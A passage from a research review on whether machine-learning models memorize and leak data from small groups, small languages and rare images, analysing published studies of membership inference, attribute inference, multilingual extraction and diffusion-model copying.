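| Adult, all | 100% | 10% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 21% |
| Black people | 10% | 9% |
| People aged 10 to 20 | 5% | 0% |

The largest effects are in very small groups. Each training set had about 11 bird pictures and about four young children, so these rates are rough even with ten repetitions. The differences between ethnic groups in the hospital data are only a few percentage points.

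People under 20 were a small group in the Adult data, but their records were almost perfectly safe. Only 3 of the 2,510 earned more than $50,000, and none of the three was in any of the training sets. The model could predict a young person's income bracket from age alone, so memorization was unnecessary. Shokri and colleagues give a similar explanation for the Black group, in which 12% had a high income, compared with 25% overall. This agrees with Feldman's theorem, under which memorization is necessary only when the rest of the data leave a label uncertain.

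The same rule can expose exceptions within a safe group. A teenager with a high income would contradict the pattern that protects the others, so the model would probably have to memorize that record, but the group's average would hardly change.

### Inferring sensitive attributes

In an attribute inference attack, the attacker knows most of a person's record and uses the model to infer a missing sensitive detail. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) infers marital status from a model trained on the Adult data to predict income. The attacker queries the model twice, once with the person's record marked as married and once as single. If only one version gives the person's true income bracket, the attacker assumes that version is right. The attacker then trains a second model on these cases to guess the rest.

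The attack was correct for 85.9% of women and 62.4% of men. Women made up about a third of the records, so the smaller group was more exposed. But Mehnaz and colleagues warn that accuracy can be misleading, since an attacker who always gives the most common answer may be right most of the time. If most of the women in the data were single, an attacker could reach part of the 85.9% without access to the model.

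The attack worked just as well on people who were not in the training data. It therefore exploits a general pattern, and the difference between women and men isn't evidence of memorization. Removing a woman's record from the training data would do little to protect her.

*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025) tested what makes a group vulnerable to this attack. The experiment used nine versions of a census dataset, gradually strengthening the correlation between marital status and income among women while weakening it among men. The attack did better on whichever group had the stronger correlation. So a large group can be more exposed than a small one, and collecting more data from a small group will not necessarily protect it.

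### Weak attacks and attacks that disagree

The clearest results above come from small classifiers and fine-tuned language models. Membership inference often looks nearly useless on large pretraining sets. Luo, Chen and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, 2026) ran eight attacks on passages with email addresses, using multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters. The AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.60, which researchers generally regard as close to guessing. The differences between English and other languages were small.

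These attacks use relatively little compute, and none involves training large numbers of comparable models. Hayes and colleagues trained models on that scale in 2025, and their stronger attack correctly identified many training texts. A near-chance result from a low-compute attack is therefore weak evidence that a group is safe. They also found a link between distinctive words and exposure, which is consistent with a higher risk for rare material but is only indirect evidence about minority communities.

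Another difficulty is that different attacks flag different records, and so do repeated runs of the same attack. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven attacks on image and tabular classifiers, and also ran each attack six times with different random seeds. It measured the overlap between two runs as the number of training records that both found divided by the number that at least one found. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the average overlap was below 0.4 for every attack that involved randomness. If two runs each find 100 training records, an overlap of 0.4 means they have about 57 in common.

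The overlap between different attacks was even lower. For most pairs, it was below 0.1 when Wang and colleagues counted only the records that each attack found in all six runs. For some attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, several runs together found about five times as many training records as a single run, but combining runs also added false positives.

The privacy onion study obtained a stable ranking only by averaging over far more models than an auditor can train. If one run of one attack finds no leakage from a small group, another attack might still find some. A high leakage rate from a single run is also unreliable when the group has only a few dozen records. Comparing groups therefore requires several attacks and several runs of each, all at the same false-positive rate.

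### Personal details that the prompt gives away

A model can also produce a correct email address or phone number that it did not memorize. If the prompt contains the name Anna Berg, a model may guess that the email address begins with "anna.berg". Luo and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the length of the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the target by the length of the target. For example, if the prompt contains nine consecutive characters of a ten-character target, the overlap is 0.9.

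Luo and colleagues tested names, email addresses and phone numbers from the models' training data in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens preceding each detail, the largest model completed 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap between the prompt and the detail was 0.90 for email addresses it completed and 0.50 for those it missed, compared with 0.85 and 0.18 for phone numbers. In many successful cases, the prompt contained a nearly identical number, such as a fax line that differed in one or two digits. When they counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language.

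They also gave the models a person's name and asked for the email address. About 80% of the correctly recovered addresses were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the name in a common way. For people whose names are in other scripts, the models succeeded only when the prompt gave the name in Latin letters. A simple count of recovered addresses could therefore suggest that the models memorized more addresses of Latin-alphabet users, when those addresses are only easier to guess.

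Testing only prompts with little overlap can miss an address that the model memorized but that is also easy to guess. Comparing people in the training data with people outside it is more informative. Luo and colleagues found that the probability of the correct detail rose with the overlap in much the same way for both groups. This suggests that most of the apparent leakage came from guessing, at least in these models.

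The criticism applies less to the experiment with area codes. Wei and colleagues compared each model with one retrained without the removed emails, and they gave both models the same text, so any cues in it could help both. But they trained their models on a small dataset five times over, which favours memorization far more than ordinary pretraining does, so their results are more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own emails than to someone whose phone number appears once on the web.

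## Language comparisons: whether small languages are memorized more

Researchers have not found a consistent link between how little text a language has and how much of that text a model memorizes. Verbatim extraction is rare in most small languages, and after fine-tuning it can be more common in English. Measures based on probability more often suggest that small languages are memorized more, but they can also reflect how software splits a language into tokens or how much the model learned about the language in general. In the clearest case of a model reproducing training text after training on many small languages, the text was in English.

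### Extraction in hundreds of languages

Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test in *MADLAD-400*, for which they collected web text in 419 languages and trained translation models on it. The usual extraction test doesn't suit a translation model, because its output is supposed to follow from its input. If the model is asked to "translate" an English passage into English, a perfect copy reveals nothing the tester didn't already have. The researchers therefore counted only text the model added. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it went on to produce 50 more tokens of the passage, word for word.

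The researchers tested 2,000 passages per language. In 257 of 370 languages, the model did not reproduce the original continuation of any passage. They also tested translation between different languages. For this test, they estimated how long a translation of the prompt should be and counted only matching text beyond that length. The model reproduced no such text in 130 of 146 languages. Some languages with little data had higher memorization rates than others, but there was no strong correlation between the amount of data and memorization.

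Leakage is still possible after a result of zero in 2,000. If the true rate were 0.15%, the test would have a 5% chance of finding no cases. But it could easily have detected a rate like the 0.9% that Barmina and colleagues found for passages with a single copy, which would produce about 18 cases in 2,000.

The rates may be low partly because Kudugunta and colleagues had removed lines that recurred across documents. They found large amounts of Bible text in 141 of the 498 languages they first examined, so without this step the model might have reproduced it in many of them. The test also required exact matches, and they found more memorization when they accepted outputs 90% similar to the training text.

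They cite the technical report on PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, for the concern that languages in the long tail may be more vulnerable. They made canaries by that report's method, randomly altering real text. These canaries share features of the natural data but are still outliers. They planted about 1.9 million canaries for other researchers to use.

### Comparing a language with its relatives

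A correlation across all languages can hide a pattern among related ones. When a language has relatives with much more training text, as Faroese does, its own token count understates how much relevant text the model was trained on. *Shared Path* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the amount of data matters more when similar languages are compared with each other.

The researchers' main model, mGPT-101, has 560 million parameters, and they analysed 95 of its languages. They sampled up to 50,000 training passages per language, gave the model the opening of each, and scored its prediction of the next 15 tokens. Of the four scores they used, one required an exact match, two gave credit for partial overlap, and one was based on the probability the model assigned to the correct tokens.

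To find similar languages, they ran translations of the same sentences through the model and compared its internal representations of each language. Two languages count as neighbours if their similarity reaches a threshold. The graph-based coefficient is then

$$\rho_G = \frac{\sum (m_i-m_j)(t_i-t_j)}{\sqrt{\sum (m_i-m_j)^2 \, \sum (t_i-t_j)^2}}$$

where *m* is a language's memorization score, *t* is its number of training tokens, and each sum runs over all pairs of neighbours. A value near −1 means that, within pairs of similar languages, the one with less data is usually memorized more.

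Suppose there are four languages. A and B are neighbours, and so are C and D.

| Invented language | Training tokens | Memorization rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 billion | 3% |
| B | 6 billion | 4% |
| C | 3 billion | 1% |
| D | 1 billion | 2% |

In each pair, the smaller language has the higher memorization rate, so the graph-based coefficient is −1. The ordinary correlation across all four languages is 0.66, which suggests instead that models memorize large languages more.

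The real figures for mGPT-101 all point in the same direction.

| Measure | Ordinary correlation | Graph-based coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| Partial overlap (BLEU) | −0.23 | −0.36 |
| Partial overlap (ROUGE-L) | −0.06 | −0.30 |
| Probability | −0.36 | −0.56 |

Languages with less training data tended to have higher memorization scores, and this tendency was stronger among similar languages. Even there, it was weak for exact matches, where a correlation of −0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the differences between similar languages.

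The coefficient also depends on the threshold. Similarity scores have a different range in each model, so Luo and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each. However, the results they report for a single model sometimes come from different thresholds. For the largest model, mGPT-13B, they report −0.13 for exact matches and −0.78 for probability. At the thresholds where the probability figure is −0.78, the exact-match figure is +0.17. Raising the threshold from 0.34 to 0.36 moves the exact-match coefficient from −0.10 to +0.18. The evidence that this model recites smaller languages more is therefore very fragile, although its probability result is negative at every threshold they tried.

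A high threshold also leaves many languages without neighbours, and these drop out of the calculation. For mGPT-1.3B, the exact-match coefficient is −0.49, while the ordinary correlation is +0.22. But 26 of the 48 languages have no neighbours at that threshold, so the −0.49 is calculated from the other 22.

The mT5 models, which fill in missing words, mostly do not show the pattern.

| Model | Exact match, graph-based | Probability, graph-based |
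|---|---|---|
| mT5-small | 0.12 | −0.53 |
| mT5-base | −0.15 | 0.03 |
| mT5-large | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The only strongly negative figure comes from a threshold that leaves 70 of 95 languages without neighbours. Luo and colleagues suggest that mT5's different architecture explains the exceptions. The mT5 models were also tested differently, since they had to fill several short gaps, and mT5-large often produced broken text. Even so, mT5-base and mGPT-101 share their training data and tokenizer, but their coefficients for probability are 0.03 and −0.56, so the amount of text in each language can't explain the pattern by itself.

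The differences between languages are nevertheless stable. The languages' exact-match rates in mGPT-1.3B and mGPT-13B have a correlation of 0.92. One possible reason is the kind of web page common in each language. The published examples of recited text include a Danish hotel description, a garbled German shopping page and an English page of wallpaper downloads. A language with many such pages would probably have a high rate whatever its size.

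### The same text in five languages

Web collections in different languages also differ in content. Satvaty, Visman and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization is Language-Sensitive*, reduced this problem by using parallel texts, which have the same content in English, Dutch, Slovenian, Polish and Czech. They tested Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, trained mostly on English. The other four languages make up less than 1% of the training data, though they are not small languages in the ordinary sense.

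One collection contains European Parliament proceedings, which were already in Pythia's training data. The other contains medical documents, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on them for each language. The table shows how often the largest model reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly.

| | English | Dutch | Slovenian | Polish | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical documents, after fine-tuning | 26.79% | 17.87% | 21.91% | 23.07% | 19.65% |
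| Parliament, after pretraining only | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.11% |

After fine-tuning, English passages were the easiest to extract at all four model sizes. Satvaty and colleagues suggest that the models already wrote English well and so needed to learn less to complete an English passage. This fits Borkar and colleagues' finding that passages a model can already partly predict are easier to extract.

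After pretraining alone, the order was reversed, but even in Polish the model completed only one or two passages in a thousand. Satvaty and colleagues suggest that English text from later in training had overwritten more of what the models stored from the English proceedings.

A simpler explanation is that the test was easier in Polish. Pythia's tokenizer splits the Polish medical documents into 2.33 times as many tokens as the English ones. Satvaty and colleagues allowed for this in the prompts, which had 32 tokens in English and 74 in Polish. But they required the model to produce 16 correct tokens in every language, and 16 Polish tokens cover about as much text as seven English ones.

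For the medical documents, the English lead is therefore probably larger than the table shows. A Polish ending as long as the English one would have about 37 tokens. If errors at each token were independent, the Polish rate would fall from 23% to about 3%. The real fall would be smaller, because a model that has reproduced 16 tokens correctly is likely to get the next ones right too. For the parliamentary proceedings, the short endings could explain the entire difference, since a few words of a standard formula may be enough for a match.

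Satvaty and colleagues also conclude that the four other languages are more vulnerable to membership inference. They base this on the perplexity ratio, the model's perplexity on a text before training divided by its perplexity afterwards. The ratio was higher for these languages after both pretraining and fine-tuning. But they calculated it only for training texts, with no unseen texts for comparison.

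Fine-tuning a model on Dutch medical documents teaches it about Dutch medical writing in general, so its perplexity also falls on documents it has not seen.

| | Perplexity before | After, training texts | After, unseen texts | Ratio, training texts | Ratio, unseen texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12 | 8 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Dutch | 40 | 10 | 12 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

The ratio is much higher in Dutch than in English. In English, the ratio for training texts is about 1.4 times the ratio for unseen texts, compared with only 1.2 times in Dutch. If individual texts vary by similar proportions in both languages, the attack works better in English.

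The ratios after pretraining have the same problem. Satvaty and colleagues used a version of the model from a quarter of the way through training as their "before" model. After that point, the model may simply have improved more at Dutch than at English. The eight attacks on multilingual models in the previous section did include unseen text, and their success differed little between English and other languages.

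### How tokenizers and context length affect the comparison

Unequal token counts affect most comparisons between languages. In *Translation or Recitation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) applied one multilingual tokenizer to parallel test sentences in many languages. The sentences averaged 34 tokens in French and 56 in Bambara, a West African language. A 50-token ending would therefore cover about 60% as much content in Bambara as in French.

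Splitting words into small pieces also makes each piece easier to predict. Suppose a tokenizer treats "watering" as one token in English but splits the corresponding word in a small language into five. Once a model has the first two or three pieces, the remaining ones may be almost certain. Exact-match rates and average probabilities can then rise without more memorization. Luo and colleagues scored 15 tokens in every language, so this effect could explain part of the link they found between small amounts of data and high probabilities.

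A fixed prompt length has the opposite effect, because the same number of tokens gives the model less context in a language whose words are split into more tokens. Luo and colleagues found that lengthening the prompt from 35 tokens to 135 raised mGPT-101's exact-match rate from 0.22% to 0.56%. The equivalent change raised mT5-base's rate from 0.07% to 0.90%.

If both lengths are fixed, as in the MADLAD-400 copying test, the short context lowers the rate in small languages and the short ending raises it. There is no general way to tell which effect is larger. A fairer test would match the amount of text in both parts across languages, using parallel passages where they exist and character counts otherwise, and would include unseen text in each language.

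Yami, an indigenous language of Taiwan, has about 0.36 tokens per character, compared with 0.24 for English, so a fixed number of tokens covers less text in Yami. This difference is much smaller than Chen and colleagues suggest when they report that the tokenizer splits Taiwan's indigenous languages almost character by character. They use the higher figure of the two languages in each translation pair, and for Yami that figure comes from Chinese.

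### Redundancy in the text

Some texts are easier to recite because they repeat the same phrases. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2026) measured redundancy as how much information neighbouring words give about each other. They fine-tuned models on medical texts in four languages and then attacked them in several ways.

| Language | Redundancy | Different passages extracted with five-word prompts | Membership inference AUC |
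|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.80 | Under 1,000 | 0.569 |
| Spanish | 7.02 | Over 6,000 | 0.497 |
| French | 7.39 | About 1,200 | 0.521 |
| Italian | 7.79 | Over 8,000 | 0.553 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that Italian leaks most because it is the most redundant. But French is more redundant than Spanish, and about a fifth as many passages were extractable from the French model as from the Spanish one. They attribute this to French's greater variety of word endings, yet French and Spanish are almost equal on their own measure of it (1.36 and 1.35).

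The study also had to start from a different pretrained model for each language, so some of the differences between languages may come from the models. With only four languages, many explanations would fit the results. None of the four is a low-resource language, so the study provides little direct evidence about small languages.

The ranking of languages again depends on the measure. Spanish had the second-highest number of extracted passages, but membership inference in Spanish was no better than guessing. Spanish also had the narrowest spread of counterfactual scores, with more than 95% of texts below 0.02. The extraction tests used different models from the other two tests, which may explain part of this contrast. Repeated phrases could also produce it, as near-copies do.

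If redundancy does increase extraction, the kind of text a language has online may matter more than its grammar. If a small language's online text were mostly template pages, that text would be highly redundant even if its speakers' conversations were not.

### Recognizing a text in another language

A model may store a text in one language and recognize it in another. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) tested this with passages from 20 English novels. They used published translations into Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese, and made new machine translations into Sesotho, Yoruba, Maithili, Malagasy, Setswana and Tahitian. They searched for existing translations of the books into these six languages and found none.

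On average, the models named the correct book and author for 63.8% of the English passages and 47.2% of the passages from published translations. GPT-4o, the best model tested, did so for 69.4% of the newly translated passages. No translations of these books into the six languages seem to have existed before, so the model must have connected the passages with what it had learned in other languages.

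This is recognition, which is much easier than recitation. Some passages contain characters' names, which can reveal which book it is. When Srivastava and colleagues shuffled the words in the published translations, accuracy fell by only about 7%, so the models did not need to know the exact wording. When they hid a character's name in the new translations, GPT-4o supplied it only 6.3% of the time. They did not test whether models could continue the passages in the six languages, because there was no established text to compare the output with.

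The experiment shows that a model can recognize well-known English material in languages with little text. It doesn't show whether a model can recognize a text that exists only in Tahitian when someone presents it in English, which matters more to Tahitian writers. The result makes such recognition plausible, but a famous novel appears in far more documents than most Tahitian texts do.

### Reciting translations

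Models can also recite a stored text when given input in another language. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Bloomz, a multilingual model that had trained on the FLORES-200 translation test, which contains the same sentences in about 200 languages. They scored Bloomz with BLEU, which rates how closely an output's wording matches a reference translation, from 0 to 100.

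Bloomz scored an implausibly high 40 to 90 when translating these sentences into languages such as Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. On two other collections, it scored close to zero when translating English into the same three languages. It was therefore reproducing the reference translations from memory.

Bloomz's scores depended less on the input than one might expect. It had never trained on Ewe or Maori, but it scored above 10 when translating from them into a few other languages. When Tan and colleagues paraphrased the Vietnamese sentences, Bloomz still scored 62 for translation into Tamil. Replacing every name in the input lowered its scores by 10 to 20 points. But Llama 3.1 8B, which had reportedly not trained on the test, also lost about 10 points, because a correct translation of the new names no longer matches the old reference. So names are only part of what triggers the recitation.

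Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on FLORES sentences, pairing English with ten other languages, until it had memorized them. Its BLEU scores rose by up to 16 points even for pairs it had not trained on, such as French to Tamil. A separate measure of meaning fell for most pairs, which suggests the model had become worse at translating sentences it had not memorized.

Bloomz scored close to zero when translating into Bambara, Fon and Kikuyu, although its training data included these languages. It may have learned too little of them to reproduce even text it had trained on. Its developers did not specify which translation directions they used, so it may also have seldom had to produce these languages during training.

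### A translator that recited English Bible verses

Most small languages have no parallel text as varied as FLORES, and machine translators for them are often trained on the Bible. *Fixing Rogue Memorization in Many-to-One Multilingual Translators of Extremely-Low-Resource Languages* (Cavalin, Domingues and colleagues, 2024) describes translators into English for 39 Indigenous languages of Brazil and neighbouring countries. The researchers trained them on the New Testament, holding back the Gospel of Matthew for testing.

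They fine-tuned two existing models, sometimes on one language at a time and sometimes on all 39 together. The combined training data had 162,225 verse pairs, but no language had more than 6,381, so the same English verse appeared about 25 times per epoch on average, each time with a different Indigenous translation. They trained mBART50, the larger model, for four epochs, which comes to about 100 repetitions of each English verse.

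The 39-language version of mBART50 produced only 3,951 different outputs for 25,808 test verses. Many were English verses from the training data that were unrelated to the input. For an Apalaí verse in which a mother asks Jesus to let her sons sit beside him, the model output a verse from Luke about foxes having dens.

The number of different outputs is limited evidence of memorization. No language had more than 970 test verses, so the 25,808 inputs had only about 970 different meanings, and a perfectly consistent translator might produce fewer different outputs than the faulty one did. A better measure is the distance in meaning between each output and the nearest English verse in the training data, where zero is an exact match. This distance averaged 0.14 for the 39-language model and 0.62 for models trained on one language each, which confirms that the 39-language model was mostly reproducing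 training verses.

Average translation scores can hide this problem. A version of mBART50 trained on ten related languages had an average BLEU score of 12.3, compared with 9.5 for separate models of the same languages, but its scores varied almost twice as much. Mark and Luke retell much of Matthew, so a verse recited from either could sometimes be nearly right by chance and raise the average. Cavalin and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers always report the variation in scores and look at the outputs.

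All the recited text was English, and the Indigenous languages were only inputs. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that models leak Indigenous-language text more than English text. It shows that combining many small languages can cause a model to memorize text in the large language they are all translated into, because the same passages are repeated many times. Speakers of the Indigenous languages are still harmed, because they get fluent English sentences unrelated to what they wrote.

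Training a model to translate from English into the 39 languages would test more directly whether models reproduce memorized text in small languages. Each Indigenous verse would be an output, but would appear only once per epoch.

### Varied wording as a remedy

If the model recited English verses because they were repeated, varying their wording should reduce the recitation. Cavalin and colleagues collected ten English versions of the Bible, enough to pair each of the model's ten languages with a different one. The model could then learn from the same Indigenous verses without training on identical English sentences ten times.

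| Ten-language model | Same English text | Varied English text |
|---|---|---|
| Different outputs for 7,498 test verses | 6,405 | 7,464 |
| Average distance from nearest training verse, test inputs | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Average distance from nearest training verse, training inputs | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| BLEU | 12.3 | 10.4 |

After the remedy, the model largely stopped reciting. Its BLEU score fell, but another score, which depends more on meaning, rose from 0.385 to 0.408. The lower BLEU score may be more accurate, because recitations that happen to match the reference translation no longer raise it. The BLEU score is still low, so the model is still not a good translator.

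The ten-language model was also a mild case, since its outputs for 85% of the test verses already differed from one another before the change. Cavalin and colleagues did not try the remedy on the 39-language model, where it would require up to 39 English versions. They suggest that language models could write the additional ones. The versions would need to differ substantially, because Shilov and colleagues found that lightly altered copies still add to memorization.

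For small languages, rephrasing has an advantage over deduplication because it keeps all of the Indigenous text in the training data. If a developer deduplicated by keeping only one pair for each English verse, most of that text would disappear.

### Test scores that retrieval can match

High translation scores in a small language can also result from test sentences that closely resemble the training data. Chen and colleagues measured this with a program that finds the training sentence most similar to each test sentence and outputs its stored translation. The program's BLEU score shows how well a system could do by recitation alone.

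Across the language pairs they collected, this score explained 58% of the variation in published translation results, while the number of training sentences explained about 0.1%.

| Source language | BLEU from retrieval | BLEU from translation model |
|---|---|---|
| Akkadian | 32.1 | 44.4 |
| Ancient Egyptian | 23.4 | 34.5 |
| Average of five large languages, limited to 10,000 sentences | 3.2 | 16.3 |

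The surviving texts in Akkadian and Ancient Egyptian are limited and resemble one another, so a system can score well on them without learning much of the language. The published models may still have been translating rather than reciting memorized text, because they scored higher than retrieval did, and a test that is easy for retrieval may also be easy for a model that translates.

MADLAD-400 and *Shared Path* compared languages by the amount of training data but did not count the copies and near-copies within each language. A study that counted them could test whether extraction depends on how much text a language has or on how repetitive that text is.

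## Images, voices and music: copying and likeness in thinly covered genres

Image generators copy pictures that occur many times in their training data more readily than pictures that occur once, much as language models do with text. Imitating a person's face or an artist's style is a separate ability, which required between about a hundred and several hundred training images in the models that researchers have tested. People and styles with few images online are therefore harder to imitate, but a model may still copy one of those images, especially if someone prompts it with a distinctive caption. Most measurements are averages that don't compare genres or communities.

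### Copies and likenesses

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, software mixes a picture *x* with random noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The value of *a_t* runs from 1, which leaves the picture clean, to 0, which leaves only noise. The model estimates the noise, and its loss is the squared error of that estimate. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps, often with a caption to guide the model. Different random starts normally produce different pictures, even with the same caption.

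*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) counted a generated picture as a copy if its pixel distance from a training picture was 0.15 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, produced a recognizable likeness that was not a copy by this measure, because it was more than 0.3 away from even the closest training pictures.

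Counting every picture within a fixed distance of a training picture as a copy can wrongly include plain pictures. Among the small photographs of CIFAR-10, nearly all the matches closer than 0.05 were blue skies or green landscapes, so the researchers instead required the nearest training picture to be unusually close compared with the next nearest ones. This serves the same purpose as testing a language model on text from outside its training data.

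### Duplicated pictures and outliers

To find copies, Nasr and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the captions of the most duplicated pictures in its training data. They generated 500 images per caption and looked for groups of at least ten nearly identical images. They did the same on a smaller scale with Google's Imagen. They also targeted outliers, the pictures whose content differed most, on average, from that of their 1,000 nearest neighbours.

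| Model | Pictures targeted | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 94 (109 with copies found by eye) |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |

The three outliers from Imagen each appeared only once in its training data, so a picture can leak without any duplicates. But the test didn't compare them with ordinary pictures that also appeared once, so it doesn't show that unusual pictures leak more. At about the same time, Somepalli and colleagues found copies without trying to attack the model, but Nasr and colleagues point out that this work mainly measured similarity of content, a looser standard.

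Both models date from 2022, and current generators may have different rates. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) presents a way to steer a text-to-image model away from memorized pictures during generation. The method covers verbatim copies and template copies, which keep a picture's layout but change some details.

Membership inference gave the opposite ranking, as it does for text. In diffusion models that Nasr and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the pictures easiest to identify as training data looked very unusual, and the hardest all had duplicates. Removing 5,275 near-duplicates from the collection reduced the number of training pictures a model copied in about a million generated images from 1,280 to 986. Deduplication reduced copying much more for text, although the researchers expect it to help more in large web collections of images than it did here.

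### How long a model trains before it copies

A diffusion model usually learns to make good pictures before it starts to copy its training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured the interval between these two points by training models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training photograph was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

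The main model needed about 100,000 training steps to make good faces, regardless of how many photographs it was trained on. It began copying after roughly 300 steps per photograph, so copying would start at about 300,000 steps with 1,000 photographs and at about 3 million with 10,000. With fewer than about 330 photographs, the model would start copying before it could make good faces.

The delay grew with the size of the collection even when every step used all the photographs, so it is not just a result of smaller collections being repeated more often in the same number of steps. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to neural networks learning smooth functions first. A smooth function can capture what faces have in common. To reproduce each photograph, the model has to learn a function that changes abruptly from one photograph to the next, which takes longer when there are more of them.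 Above a certain number of photographs, which depends on the model, it cannot learn that function at all.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one image model on 200 woodcuts from a small regional tradition and another on 20,000 film posters. If the number of steps before copying starts is proportional to the number of images here too, the woodcut model would start copying after a hundredth as many steps. A default step count that is safe for the posters could then be far too high for the woodcuts. The developer can stop training on the woodcuts earlier, and a model that already draws well may need few steps to learn the style. This example is an inference, because the main experiments trained models from scratch. Their step counts also don't carry over, because they come from a slower training method than most developers use.

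The result also concerns the size of the whole training set. Two hundred woodcuts among a billion pictures are a different case, because the model trains on the other pictures too.

### Common pictures can be copied first

In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found that models copied typical training examples before unusual ones when each example appeared only once. They trained models on 20,000 different strings from an artificial grammar in which some rules were more common than others. At intervals during training, they generated 100,000 strings and noted which training strings appeared for the first time. Strings built with common rules appeared earlier.

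They then trained a model on 10,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled with 40 attributes such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". The model copied faces with common combinations of attributes earlier than faces with rare ones. The test for a copy probably didn't cause this result, because the test, which Bonnaire and colleagues also used, makes it harder for a photograph with close neighbours to count as copied.

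Models can also copy parts of an example before they copy the whole. Some overlap with the training data is inevitable, so the researchers corrected for it:

$$\lambda = \frac{s-f}{1-f}$$

Here *f* is the share of all valid fragments that occur in the training data, and *s* is the share of generated fragments that do. If *f* is 40% and *s* is 70%, λ is 0.5, which is what we would expect if the model copied half its fragments and drew the rest at random from all valid ones. In the experiments, λ rose before the models copied any whole strings, and it rose fastest for fragments built with common rules. Around the time the fragment copying began, the models also produced too many common features and too few rare ones. A small group can therefore be under-represented in a model's output before the model copies anyone.

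These models generated pictures without being given a caption, so the results show what a model copies when nobody asks for anything specific. An attacker who knows a picture's caption can use it to ask for something rare.

### Rare features in medical scans

The most direct test of what captions do comes from medical imaging. In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) planted small visible marks in chest X-rays, trained diffusion models on the images, and checked whether the marks reappeared in the models' output. The model has copied an X-ray if the mark reappears with the original patient's chest, but has learned the mark as a feature if it reappears in an X-ray of a different chest.

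Without captions, copying depended heavily on the number of training images. A model trained on 875 X-rays copied the marked one 47 times in 30,000 generated images, somewhat more than the 34 expected if it had reproduced every training image equally often. By the same calculation, a model trained on 7,001 X-rays would have copied it about four times, but it never generated the mark with the original chest.

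They then trained models on about 38,000 X-rays and attached marks either to those with the most unusual descriptions or to those with the most common ones. The table shows how many generated images reproduced both a mark and an original X-ray.

| Description given to the model | Mark on 1 X-ray | On 5 | On 10 | On 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual report text | 0 | 47 | 108 | 180 |
| Common report text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
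| Rare diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| Common diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected from exact recall | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

An unusual report belongs to a single X-ray, so prompting the model with that report can reproduce the image. The common report text belonged to 50 X-rays, and the model responded to it with an image of a typical chest. A patient with a distinctive report is therefore more exposed to someone who knows the report's wording, but a feature of that patient's X-ray may be missing from the images the model generates for everyone else.

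The zeros in the first column are weak evidence that a unique mark is safe, because each comes from one X-ray that the model had only about ten chances to reproduce. Dombrowski and Kainz conclude that models either forget a rare feature or copy the whole image, but there were exceptions. When given the rare diagnosis, for example, the model generated 38 images with the mark that was on 20 X-rays, and 16 of the 38 did not match an original patient.

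Other studies of medical images report very different rates of copying:

- *RELICT-NI*, a study of synthetic brain scans, judged 90% of the generated CT scans to be replicas of training scans, but only 10% of the generated images of blood vessels.
- Dar and colleagues detected memorization in about 37% of patient scans across several kinds of imaging, according to *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026).
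- In *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI*, synthetic tumours resembled training examples more closely than healthy anatomy did. The researchers suggest that this is because each tumour has a more individual shape and position.

The tumours were common in the training data, so they were sparse only in that they had few similar neighbours. The rates also depend on how researchers define a copy. *CheXGenBench* (2025) uses a network that estimates whether two X-rays come from the same patient, so it can flag a patient even if the pixels differ. These figures compare kinds of scan and anatomy, so they cannot show whether patients from minority communities are more exposed.

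### How many images a likeness takes

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated an "imitation threshold", the number of training images a model needs before it can produce a recognizable face or style. The direct method would be to train many models with different numbers of images of the same person, which is far too expensive. They compared different people within one model instead:

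1. Choose 400 people whose names appear in captions in the training data.
2. Estimate how many training images really show each person, since on average only 60% of the images whose captions gave a name did.
3. Generate 1,000 images of each person and use face-recognition software to score their similarity to the training images.
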